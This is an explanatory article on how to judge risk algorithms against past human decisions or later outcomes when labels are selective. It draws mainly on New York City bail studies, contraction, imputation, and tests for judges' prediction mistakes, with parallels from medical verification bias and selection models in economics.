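# Judging AI decisions against past human choices or against outcomes

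## What past decisions and later outcomes can each show

Courts, banks and hospitals use statistical models to estimate risks, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a borrower will default, or a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that these estimates help determine who goes home before trial, who gets a loan and who gets treatment. The models range from short points checklists to large AI systems. In most of these settings, a person still makes the decision and the model only advises. Anyone considering adopting a model, or letting it decide alone, will want to know whether its advice is better than the decisions people already make. The record of past cases is the obvious place to look.

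An analyst can score a model against two kinds of labels from that record. A decision label records what a person decided in a past case, and the analyst treats that decision as the correct answer. If the judge released a defendant, for example, "release" is correct. An outcome label records what happened after the decision, such as a missed court date, a default or a heart attack. Every past case has a decision label, but many have no outcome label, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, an applicant cannot default on a loan the bank refused, and a test the doctor never ordered has no result. Data have selective labels when the outcome appears only for cases where the human made a particular choice.

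A short equation captures the problem. Let C be the human's choice, with C = 1 for the choice that lets the outcome appear (release, lend, test) and C = 0 for the other. Let Y\* be the outcome that would follow from C = 1, so that Y\* = 1 for a defendant who would miss court if released. The file then contains

Y = C · Y\*

Y equals Y\* for a released defendant but is zero for a detained one, whatever Y\* is. An analyst who treats those zeros as observed outcomes will therefore count every detained defendant as safe to release. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies the same equation, in different notation, to consumer loans, pretrial release and medical tests.

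### One thousand defendants

Suppose a judge has decided 1,000 bail cases, releasing 700 defendants and detaining 300. An analyst then runs an algorithm over the same files. It also picks 700 people to release, most but not all of whom the judge released.

| | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 600 | 72 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 33 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | unknown |
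| Both detain | 200 | unknown |

The judge's failure rate, meaning the share of released defendants who miss court, is (72 + 33) / 700, or 15%. The algorithm's failure rate is uncertain because the data don't show how many of its extra 100 releases would have missed court. If none would have, the rate is 72 / 700, or 10.3%. If all would have, it is 172 / 700, or 24.6%. These figures are bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and any stated assumptions allow. Because they rest on no assumptions, they form the worst-case range. The judge's 15% lies inside that range, so this evidence can't show which of the two is better.

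The files are enough to calculate a break-even point. The algorithm would detain 100 people whom the judge released, 33 of whom missed court, and release another 100 whom the judge detained. It does better than the judge if fewer than 33 of the second group would miss court, however one weighs a missed court date against a needless detention. If x of them would miss court, switching from the judge to the algorithm changes the number of missed court dates by x − 33. It changes the number of needless detentions by the same amount, because the algorithm needlessly detains 67 people in the first group and the judge needlessly detains 100 − x in the second, and 67 − (100 − x) = x − 33. The 200 people whom both would detain don't affect the comparison because they are detained either way.

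The argument holds only if the judge and the algorithm release equally many people, because either could lower the failure rate by releasing fewer. Here both have a leniency of 70%, where leniency is the share of cases in which a decision-maker makes the choice that lets us see the outcome.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) simplifies a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues to show that the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the human turned down and the AI would approve. In the example, one row of the table contains these cases, 100 out of 1,000. Divided by the algorithm's 700 releases, they give the gap of 14.3 points. With only ten such cases, the gap would be 1.4 points. The more people an algorithm would release whom judges have been detaining, the less old files can show about it, which is a problem for anyone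 hoping to find large improvements in those files.

Outcome labels can test a model where it is stricter than the human, but not where it is more lenient. D'Amour, who works at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. If the model would have refused a loan that the loan officer had made, it was easy to check because the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. But there was no repayment record for applicants the officer had turned down, so the company couldn't check the model's decisions to lend to them.

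### What agreement measures

Decision labels, by contrast, exist for every case. The algorithm matches the judge on 600 releases and 200 detentions, so it agrees in 80% of cases, and the analyst can compute that figure without knowing what anyone did after release. If the judge had seen the algorithm's advice before deciding, each of the other 200 cases would be an override, a human decision that goes against an algorithm's recommendation.

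Scoring by agreement counts all 200 disagreements as the algorithm's errors. Yet in 33 of them, the judge released someone who then missed court and whom the algorithm would have held. A perfect copy of the judge would score 100% and still have a failure rate of 15%. Because of this agreement ceiling, no model can score higher than a copy of the human, and a model that improves on the human has to score lower. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) write in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that treating human annotations as ground truth "implicitly assumes the superiority of the human".

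One can work out how large the distortion is if one knows how often the humans err. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does so for people who grade a model's answers. Let θ be the share of answers that are truly right, s the share of right answers that the graders accept, and α the share of wrong answers that they accept by mistake. The model's measured accuracy is then

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

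If graders have s = 0.9 and α = 0.2, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86.5%, and a model that is right 60% of the time scores 62%. Human error therefore lowers the stronger model's score by 8.5 points and raises the weaker model's by 2. Solving the equation for θ requires knowing s and α as well as r. Finding s and α requires a set of cases where the truth is known, and no such set exists for detained defendants.

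Xu and colleagues try to get around this by using several human labels per case. They prove two bounds. First, the average annotator's true accuracy is at most the square root of the average rate at which annotators agree, provided that one annotator's being right does not make another less likely to be right. That average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little when there are many annotators. If agreement is 81%, the average annotator is right at most 90% of the time. Second, the model's true accuracy is at least the rate at which it matches the majority label, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. If both conditions hold, a model that matches the majority 93% of the time is more accurate than the average annotator in this example.

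The result is elegant, but evidence based on agreement with the majority is hard to apply to bail decisions. A model trained on judges' decisions also learns their mistakes, and a perfect copy repeats every one, so the second proviso fails where it is needed. Court files also tend to hold only one decision per defendant, so there are no pairs of judges to compare.

Agreement among AI models is no better evidence that a judgment is correct than agreement with people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three AI models judged reviewers' comments on papers from Nature-family journals. Agreement between the models on whether a comment was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance. Agreement between the models and human experts was 0.43 to 0.55, and agreement among the experts was 0.44. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human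 one, and the study had no direct evidence of which standard was closer to the truth.

Decision labels can still be useful for training. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's 1970 finding that a model trained to mimic experts can predict better than the experts themselves. The usual explanation is that the model applies an expert's general rule without the day-to-day inconsistency. Scoring the model on its agreement with the experts would penalize these improvements.

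Some tests can reveal errors without using past decisions or later outcomes as labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of that time, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Passing such a test, though, is weak evidence that a model can predict who will miss court.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

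Most attempts to score a model on outcomes rely on an assumption to fill in the missing ones. The most common is selection on observables, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, those with and without outcomes carry the same risk. Suppose the algorithm's extra 100 releases have the same recorded features as released defendants of whom 20% missed court. The analyst then assumes 20 failures among them, which makes the algorithm's failure rate 92 / 700, or 13.1%, and the algorithm comes out ahead. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) obtain a single answer about how accuracy trades off against fairness between groups if they make this assumption and every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. But without any restriction on who was selected, they obtain a set of possible answers.

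The assumption fails when the human had private information, meaning facts the human saw when deciding that are missing from the model's data. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who can see that a patient is in pain when the record doesn't mention it. Likewise, a judge who released some defendants and held others with the same record may have had a reason, but the files look the same whether or not it was a good one. If it was, perhaps 40 of the 100 would have missed court rather than 20, in which case the algorithm's rate is 16% and the judge did better. If the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's clothes, the estimate of 20 may be about right.

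An analyst can also make an assumption between these two extremes. Rambachan and colleagues ask for a stated limit on how far the unobserved cases may differ from observed cases with the same features, and compute the range that follows. If the 100 would fail at a rate between 20% and 35%, the algorithm's failure rate lies between 13.1% and 15.3%. This range is much narrower than the worst-case range but still includes the judge's 15%. The algorithm does worse than the judge only if the 100 would fail at a rate above 33%, and people who know the court can debate whether a rate that high is believable.

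Facts from outside the data can also help estimate outcomes for people who weren't tested. Balachandar and colleagues studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of the women tested. From the data alone, any number of the untested women could have had it, from none to all. But the rate among all such women is about 2% according to cancer statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. Because this is only an average, the researchers needed further assumptions about how women came to have the test to estimate which untested women were at risk.

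Other fields have their own ways of handling missing outcomes. Lenders use reject inference, a family of methods that assign likely repayment outcomes to applicants who were turned down. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, treatment decisions had left some patients without an observable recovery outcome, so experts gave their best guess of what would have happened. Predictions for these patients are therefore judged against human opinion, and the study sensibly scores them separately from cases where the outcome is certain.

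Leaving out the missing cases is also an assumption. A common measure of a risk model is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower is worse. An AUROC computed only on released defendants measures how well the model ranks people whom a judge already thought safe enough to release, not how well it would rank all defendants. Training only on selected cases causes a similar problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a deployed model accepts only one type of applicant and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model's single weight to the highest value allowed, with no outcomes from rejected applicants to correct it.

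### Other faults in outcome labels

Even a complete set of outcomes would have weaknesses. The decision may change the outcome, as when prompt care prevents the collapse that a triage model predicted. The recorded event is also often a proxy outcome, which stands in for what people care about, as re-arrest does for crime.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five problems with labels. Outcome measurement error is the gap between a proxy and the real target. Intervention effects arise when the decision changes the outcome. Selective labels means that the outcome of the option not chosen is unobserved. Selection bias means that outcomes are not missing at random, so groups whom past judges seldom released are scarce in the outcome data. Confounding occurs when private information influenced both the decision and the outcome. The last three usually occur together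 in bail data, but they don't have to. If a court released people by lottery, its data would still have selective labels, but not selection bias or confounding, and the released defendants would be representative of the rest.

Only measurement error applies when the decision can't affect the thing predicted, as when people guess how many jellybeans are in a jar. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic advice and found that 66 assumed that the label is the true target, that the person and the model have the same information, and that decisions do not affect outcomes. Such an experiment can show that a way of presenting advice helps people estimate the number of jellybeans, but it is a poor guide to what the same advice would do in a courtroom. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that evaluators in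 practice rarely have the ideal outcome, a representative sample, or both.

### From verification bias to selective labels

Medical researchers worked on this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. Measuring a screening test's accuracy requires comparing its results with patients' true condition, but doctors usually establish the true condition only in patients they already suspect of having the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error as verification bias in 1983 and proposed a correction.

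To see how the correction works, suppose that of 1,000 men, 100 test positive, all of them have a biopsy, and 30 turn out to have cancer. Of the 900 who test negative, 90 have a biopsy and 3 have cancer. Among men with a biopsy, the test caught 30 of 33 cancers, or 91%. But if 3 in 90 is the true rate among all 900 negatives, 30 of them have cancer, and the test caught only half of the 60 cancers. Applying the rate from the 90 men to all 900 assumes selection on observables, with the test result as the only observable. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that when doctors also refer patients for other reasons, such as symptoms, even the estimated shares of positives and negatives who have the disease are wrong. The corrected figure also depends on only three cancers found among the negatives, and the PSA paper's simulations found such corrections inadequate when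 a test has few false negatives.

Researchers were slow to notice verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognized. It also cites a review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

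Economists met this problem when studying wages and work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated a nonrandom sample as a missing-variable problem and applied the idea to women's labor supply, where wages are recorded only for women who have a job. His method first uses recorded features to estimate how likely each person is to be in the sample, then predicts the outcome with an extra term built from that estimate. The model allows the unrecorded influences on selection to be correlated with the unrecorded influences on the outcome. This correlation represents private information, and if it is zero, selection on observables holds. The method assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve. Balachandar and colleagues note that, without further constraints, the answer depends on this assumed shape, which gives it only weak support. From 1989,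 Charles Manski instead dropped such assumptions and reported the range of answers that remained possible. Both Rambachan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues build on his work.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave a name to data in which the human choices under study determine which outcomes are observed. Its leading example was bail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats verification bias in medicine as a closely related problem. The structure is the same, since a biopsy, like a release on bail, determines whether the outcome is observed. The 2017 paper added a method that the medical literature had lacked, called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the cases that the most lenient judge released and removes those the model ranks as riskiest, so that the model can be compared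 with stricter judges. Contraction works best with quasi-random assignment, where cases reach judges by rota or chance and each judge sees a similar mix.

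## New York City bail judges compared with a risk algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who introduced contraction, also used it in a large study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a model choosing whom to release in New York City could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. They call the first result a reduction in "crime", but in the New York results that word means failure to appear in court, not offences such as robbery. State law told judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear when setting bail, so the researchers trained their model to predict it.

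The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 whose cases reached a release decision. A judge could release a defendant outright, set an amount of bail, or refuse bail. The researchers simplified these choices by counting everyone who went home before trial as released and everyone else as detained. According to the study's working paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), 73.6% of defendants went home, and 15.2% of those then missed court. The study compared the model with judges who already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, with questions such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address.

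The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has a criminal record, and assigns the same risk to everyone who ends up on the same branch. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race or ethnicity. The researchers used 443,751 cases to build the model, measured its performance on another 110,938, and set aside 203,338 for a final test. They trained the model only on released defendants.

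The model's AUROC was 0.707 among released defendants in the test data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that we can't tell from this number whether the model would improve decisions. Even a model with a very high AUROC would add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly by risk, and a weak model would help if judges released people at random.

### The riskiest one percent

Judges released more than 90% of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and the share fell as the predicted risk rose. The riskiest 1% of defendants had a predicted 62.6% chance of missing court, but judges still released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, 62.7% were re-arrested before their cases ended, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery.

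Judges may have released only the people in this group who had something in their favor that the files don't show. If so, the released defendants should have missed court much less often than the model predicted. They missed court somewhat less often, so judges may have used a little information that isn't in the files. Across the whole risk range, predictions and outcomes matched closely.

Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a simpler, standard statistical model that adds up weighted features. It flagged many of the same defendants as the boosted trees but was less accurate at the extremes. Only 30.6% of the cases in either model's riskiest 1% were in both. Of the defendants flagged only by the boosted trees, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those flagged only by the regression. Both models did better than the judges, and the gains from the boosted trees were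 about 25% larger overall.

None of this proves that the judges made a mistake. A judge who dislikes jailing people may knowingly release someone with a 56% chance of missing court. But if the risk of missing court is her only reason to detain people, she shouldn't detain others whose chance is 20%. Evidence of a mistake therefore has to come from whom judges detain, and nobody can observe whether those people would have missed court.

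### Contraction, step by step

Contraction avoids this problem by using only defendants whom a judge released. Suppose a courthouse assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges in rotation, so that the two groups are alike on average.

1. Start with the more lenient judge. She released 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them missed court.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches the stricter judge's releases. He released 800 of his 1,000, so remove 100. The records show that 45 of those 100 missed court.
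4. Count the failures that remain. There are 120 − 45 = 75 among 800 people, while the stricter judge had 100 among his 800.

The stricter judge detained 100 more people than the lenient judge and had 20 fewer missed court dates. Detaining 100 of the lenient judge's releases at random would have prevented about 13, so the stricter judge did better than chance, but not by much. Detaining the 100 people the model flagged would have prevented 45, for a failure rate of 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for the stricter judge. If failures were spread evenly among those 100 people, detaining about 44 of them would have matched the stricter judge's 20.

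Contraction doesn't involve guessing what a detained person would have done, so *The Selective Labels Problem* could present it as a method that works even when judges have private information. But the method relies on several conditions.

The two judges must have similar caseloads. If the stricter judge saw more difficult defendants, his 100 failures would partly reflect that. Release must also mean the same thing under both judges. A defendant who has paid bail has money to lose by missing court, so a judge who sets higher bail may see fewer failures without being better at choosing whom to release. The judges must differ in leniency, and the most lenient needs enough cases for a reliable count. The method can't assess any release rate higher than hers, so in this example it can't estimate what would happen if the model released 950 people.

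The 75 failures result from the judge's and the model's decisions combined, which is a less obvious limit of contraction. The lenient judge detained 100 people before the model removed anyone, and all of them stay in jail under contraction. A model working alone might have released some. Suppose that 40 of her 100 detainees fall outside the model's 200 riskiest. To release 800 people in total, the model alone would release those 40 and detain 40 more of the people she released. If 10 of that second group missed court, the known failures would fall from 75 to 65, but up to 40 of the newly released people might also fail, so the total would be between 65 and 105. Contraction shows that the model can improve on a stricter judge's extra detentions, but it doesn't fully show how the model would perform if it made all the release decisions.

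### Whom the stricter judges jailed

Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges who heard cases in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month, and on the same day of the week, so that their caseloads would be similar. Within these groups, the judge a defendant saw depended on who was working, and defendants' recorded features were not systematically related to the judge's leniency. The researchers kept 577 groups of cases with at least five judges each and sorted the judges in each group into fifths by leniency.

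The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had detained people in order of predicted risk, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% did. The rest came from across the risk range, including people with low predicted risk. The same pattern held for the three strictest groups.

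The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people in the model's order would have reduced them by 20.1%. On average, the four stricter groups detained 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and cut missed court dates by 18.7%. Following the model's order would have cut them by 32.9% with the same number of detentions, or by the same 18.7% with a 6.3-point increase in detentions.

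These are the study's strongest results because every outcome in them comes from court records. One could still object that the lenient judges account for some of the model's success. If they were unusually good at spotting defendants with hidden risks and had already detained them, the model would be starting with a safer group.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had detained the people with hidden dangers, these predictions should have been too low, but they were about right for every group. The researchers also checked whether a judge's released defendants did better or worse than predicted at times and places where that judge was more lenient than usual, and found no detectable difference. Both checks count against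 the objection, though neither rules it out. Stricter judges might detain as many people with hidden dangers by detaining more people overall, and then the predictions would look right for both groups.

The same approach can estimate the effect of a warning that appears when a judge is about to release someone very risky. If judges obeyed every warning, raising the detention rate by one percentage point would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. This estimate doesn't require guesses about detained people either. But such warnings can only increase the number of people in jail, and many supporters of risk models hope to reduce that number.

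### Why the headline figures are less certain

The estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a different exercise, in which the model re-ranks everyone and decides every case. The model would release some people whom judges detained, so the researchers filled in their outcomes from released defendants with the same recorded features. This imputation assumes selection on observables, which contraction was designed to avoid.

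The paper's own example shows how imputing risk from released defendants could go wrong. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which aren't recorded in the files, and never release a young defendant who has one. The imputed risk for all young defendants would then come only from those without tattoos, so a model that released every young defendant would look much safer than it is.

Of the two headline figures, the reduction in jailing depends more on imputed outcomes than the reduction in missed court dates. If the model releases as many people as the judges did, it swaps defendants, detaining a high-risk person whom a judge released and freeing a lower-risk person whom a judge detained. The court recorded what the first person did, so only the second needs an imputed outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues found that most of the reduction in missed court dates came from the detentions. Reducing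 the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to about 15.4% requires freeing at least 11 of every 100 defendants, and their outcomes all have to be imputed.

The researchers also tested how much of the gain would remain if the imputed risks were too low. If judges as a whole release 70 of every 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, and the most lenient judges release 80, then a lenient judge would have released 10 of the 30 who were detained. The researchers left the risk of those 10 at 20%, because defendants released by lenient judges had missed court about as often as predicted. They multiplied the risk of the other 20 by a chosen factor. In the most extreme case, they assumed that all 20 would miss court.

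Even then, the reduction in missed court dates was still 58.3% of its original size, and the reduction in jailing was 44.2%. Applied to the published figures, that means about 14% fewer missed court dates or 18.5% fewer people in jail. These lower figures are cautious, because it is very unlikely that every person detained by a lenient judge would have missed court. They seem a better summary of what the data can support than the headline numbers, which assume that private information played no part.

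Bail also makes it harder to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Most of the released people used for the estimate either paid bail or went free because a judge thought bail unnecessary. Assuming that a detained defendant would behave as they did means assuming that the court could find a bail amount that he could pay and that would give him the same reason to return.

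The researchers repeated the re-ranking with 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban US counties. The model predicted either a missed court date or a re-arrest. The gains were smaller, with 18.8% less crime at the same release rate or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate. The pattern is at least not limited to New York. But these files don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't run contraction, and the national gains depend entirely on imputed outcomes.

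These simulations all assume that judges always follow the model's recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only experiments could show the real effect. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI advice to judges, concludes that such tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect directly.

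### A model trained to copy the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model, which they called the predicted judge. It used the same recorded features but was trained to predict whether a judge would release the defendant, without data on who missed court. To compare it with real judges, they again started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then removed those with the highest predicted chance of being detained.

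The model trained to copy the judges did better than the judges themselves. The table compares it with the second-most-lenient fifth of judges and with the model trained on outcomes.

| | Extra detention needed to cut missed court dates by 9.9% | Cut from detaining 6.6 points more |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model trained on judges' decisions | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model trained on missed court dates | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

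In this comparison, the copy achieves half of the outcome model's reduction in detentions and about a third of its extra reduction in missed court dates. The researchers estimate that its overall gain over the judges is roughly half the outcome model's.

A simplified equation separates the errors that copying removes from those it keeps. Let x be the recorded features and r(x) the true average risk of people with those features. The risk that a judge perceives in a particular case is then

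perceived risk = r(x) + b(x) + e

Here b(x) is an error that judges share about people with features x, and e is whatever else influenced the judge in that case. A model trained on many decisions averages out e and learns r(x) + b(x), whereas one trained on outcomes is meant to learn only r(x).

For example, suppose defendants with two earlier missed court dates have a 40% chance of missing another, and judges on average treat them as if the chance were 25%. One judge may act as if it were 10% and another as if it were 35%, but the copy will treat it as 25% every time. This consistency is an improvement, but the copy's estimate is still 15 points too low, and training it on more decisions from the same judges won't correct that. The New York data suggest that judges did share an error of roughly this kind, because they gave too little weight to facts such as the defendant's prior criminal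 record.

Removing the part called e made decisions better, so the unrecorded influences must have done more harm than good on average. If e had reflected useful private information, such as a relative in the courtroom who promised to bring the defendant back, removing it would have made decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the influences may include the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that behavioral research has found this kind of prediction extremely difficult for everyone, including experienced judges.

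Part of the copy's advantage might have come from pooling many judges, since the average of several opinions is often better than a single one. To test this, the researchers built separate copies of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These copies also did better than the actual decisions, which suggests that individual judges were inconsistent as well as disagreeing with each other.

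Goldberg found this effect in 1970, and psychologists call it judgmental bootstrapping. The copy would presumably agree with the judges more often than the outcome model does, so an analyst who scored both by agreement would pick the copy, even though it prevents fewer missed court dates.

Judges were least consistent about the riskiest defendants. Among low-risk defendants, the copy predicted a similar, small chance of detention for nearly everyone. Among the riskiest fifth, the predicted chances varied widely, so judges treated some high-risk types of defendant much like low-risk ones. A tool that focused on the riskiest defendants would therefore address the cases judges have the most trouble with.

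### Other aims

The argument so far depends on the assumption that judges want to detain the people most likely to miss court, but a judge may have other aims. Suppose she releases a mother of two with a 40% chance of missing court and detains a single man with a 30% chance. Under contraction, this would count as an error in ranking. But she may have judged both risks correctly and decided that jailing the mother would do more harm. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and it is the most serious objection to their conclusion that judges mispredict.

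Judges might be considering public safety despite the law, in which case a model trained on missed court dates could do better than they do on those and worse on violence. But in the re-ranking simulation, the same model also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained to predict murder, rape or robbery could cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and still do better than the judges on missed court dates.

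Judges might also be trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the model's. The researchers then capped the number of defendants the model could detain from each of these two groups at the number the judges had detained. This version kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Another version, which kept each minority group's share of the jail population no higher than its share of all defendants, also led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions.

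Full jails might have forced judges to release risky people, so the researchers also made the model match the city's actual release rate in each three-month period. The results barely changed. Judges might also have meant to detain risky defendants but set bail too low. Yet among people whom judges released with no bail at all, the riskiest 1% missed court at a rate of 59.2%, slightly higher than the rate for the riskiest 1% of all released defendants.

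These answers are fairly convincing for the aims they cover. But the tests on violence and race use imputed outcomes, so they have the same weakness as the headline figures. The files also contain nothing about jobs or families, so there is no direct way to test whether judges released some defendants because they were parents or would lose their jobs.

For these unmeasured aims, Kleinberg and colleagues draw on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia with 16 judges and 1,920 cases. Half the judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and they made more decisions in line with the guidelines than the other judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their aims well would have had no reason to change. This evidence is suggestive at best, since judges may follow guidelines because they are official, or because doing so is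 easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

More recent figures from New York show that judges and a risk tool can differ widely. Between 2021 and 2023, the city's newer release assessment recommended releasing 88% of people on their promise to return to court, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025).

| Charge | Assessment recommended release on a promise to return | Judges granted it |
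|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |

The assessment treats people charged with violent and nonviolent felonies almost alike, but judges were much stricter with those charged with violent felonies. Judges may care about the seriousness of the charge as well as the risk of a missed court date. Part of the difference may instead come from state law, which since 2020 has limited bail for many nonviolent charges. In either case, the gap alone is not evidence that judges predict badly. In at least 54% of violent felony cases, the judge declined to follow a recommendation for release. An analyst who counted all of these decisions as prediction errors would be assuming that the judge and the tool had the same goal.

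### A test that allows for aims and private information

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asked which patterns in a judge's choices could not be explained by any reasonable set of aims or by private information.

Consider a judge who weighs the harm of a missed court date against the harm of a needless detention. If the first has cost m and the second has cost d, and p is the chance that the defendant will miss court, releasing him has an expected cost of p · m and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) · d. She should release him if

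p ≤ d / (d + m)

The right-hand side is the judge's cut-off. A judge who strongly dislikes needless detention has a high cut-off, and one who worries more about missed court dates has a low one. Neither is making a mistake. A judge may also use different cut-offs for different groups, for instance if she thinks detention does more harm to young people.

The test checks whether a cut-off can explain the judge's choices. Suppose she applies the same cut-off to all defendants of the same age facing similar charges. If her predictions are accurate, everyone she releases has a risk below the cut-off and everyone she detains has a risk above it. This holds even if she uses private information, because p is the risk given everything she knows. So if any type of defendant she releases misses court more often than a type she detains would have, she has misranked the two types.

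The missing outcomes make the second half of that comparison hard to check, but other judges' decisions can help. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with no earlier missed court dates. She releases 50, of whom 5 miss court, and detains the other 50. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 similar defendants, and 9 miss court. Even if the 10 they detain would all have missed court, at most 19 in 100 defendants of this type would do so if everyone were released. The strict judge released 5 of those 19, so at most 14 of the 50 she detained, or 28%, would have missed court.

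Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants of the same age, on similar charges, who have missed court several times before, and 45% of them miss court again. Her cut-off must be at least 45% to explain these releases and at most 28% to explain the detentions. No single cut-off meets both conditions, so she must have predicted badly for at least one of the two types of defendant.

This reasoning needs one restriction on the judge's aims and another on the missing data. First, the analyst has to name some feature, such as earlier missed court dates, that matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. If she may have a separate cut-off for every combination of features, she could use 50% for people with earlier missed dates and 20% for people without, and the contradiction disappears. Second, the analyst has to limit how often detained people would have failed. Without a limit, the ceiling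 of 28% becomes 100%, and no released group can exceed it. In the abstract of a 2022 draft, Rambachan refers to both behavioral and econometric assumptions, and explains that the task is hard because researchers don't know what decision-makers want or know.

Most of the disagreement will be about the first restriction. A judge could believe that someone who has repeatedly missed court deserves less leniency, whatever the current risk, and then earlier missed dates would affect her aims as well as her predictions. But this belief would make her stricter with that group, and in the example she was more lenient. Her aims could explain her choices only if she preferred to spare people with a history of missing court. An objection that specific is easier to debate than the general complaint that judges might care about something else.

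Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that "at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes," as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, because a judge who passes may still be making mistakes that the ceilings are too loose to reveal. The result doesn't show that most judges mispredict, however. The finding is narrower than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied groups of judges rather than testing each one, but it makes more allowance for what judges may know and want.

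Rambachan also estimated that using an algorithm only where judges make systematic mistakes would improve on the existing system. Replacing judges for every defendant had mixed effects, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detentions. Where a judge isn't making systematic mistakes, her private information may be worth more than the model's consistency, and full replacement loses that information. The predicted judge's success showed only that unrecorded influences did more harm than good on average, so some judges may still know things worth keeping. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for such judges among those who overrule an algorithm.

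## Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see a risk score before deciding and are free to ignore it. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. Their overrides made decisions less accurate on average, but a small group of judges did better than the algorithm.

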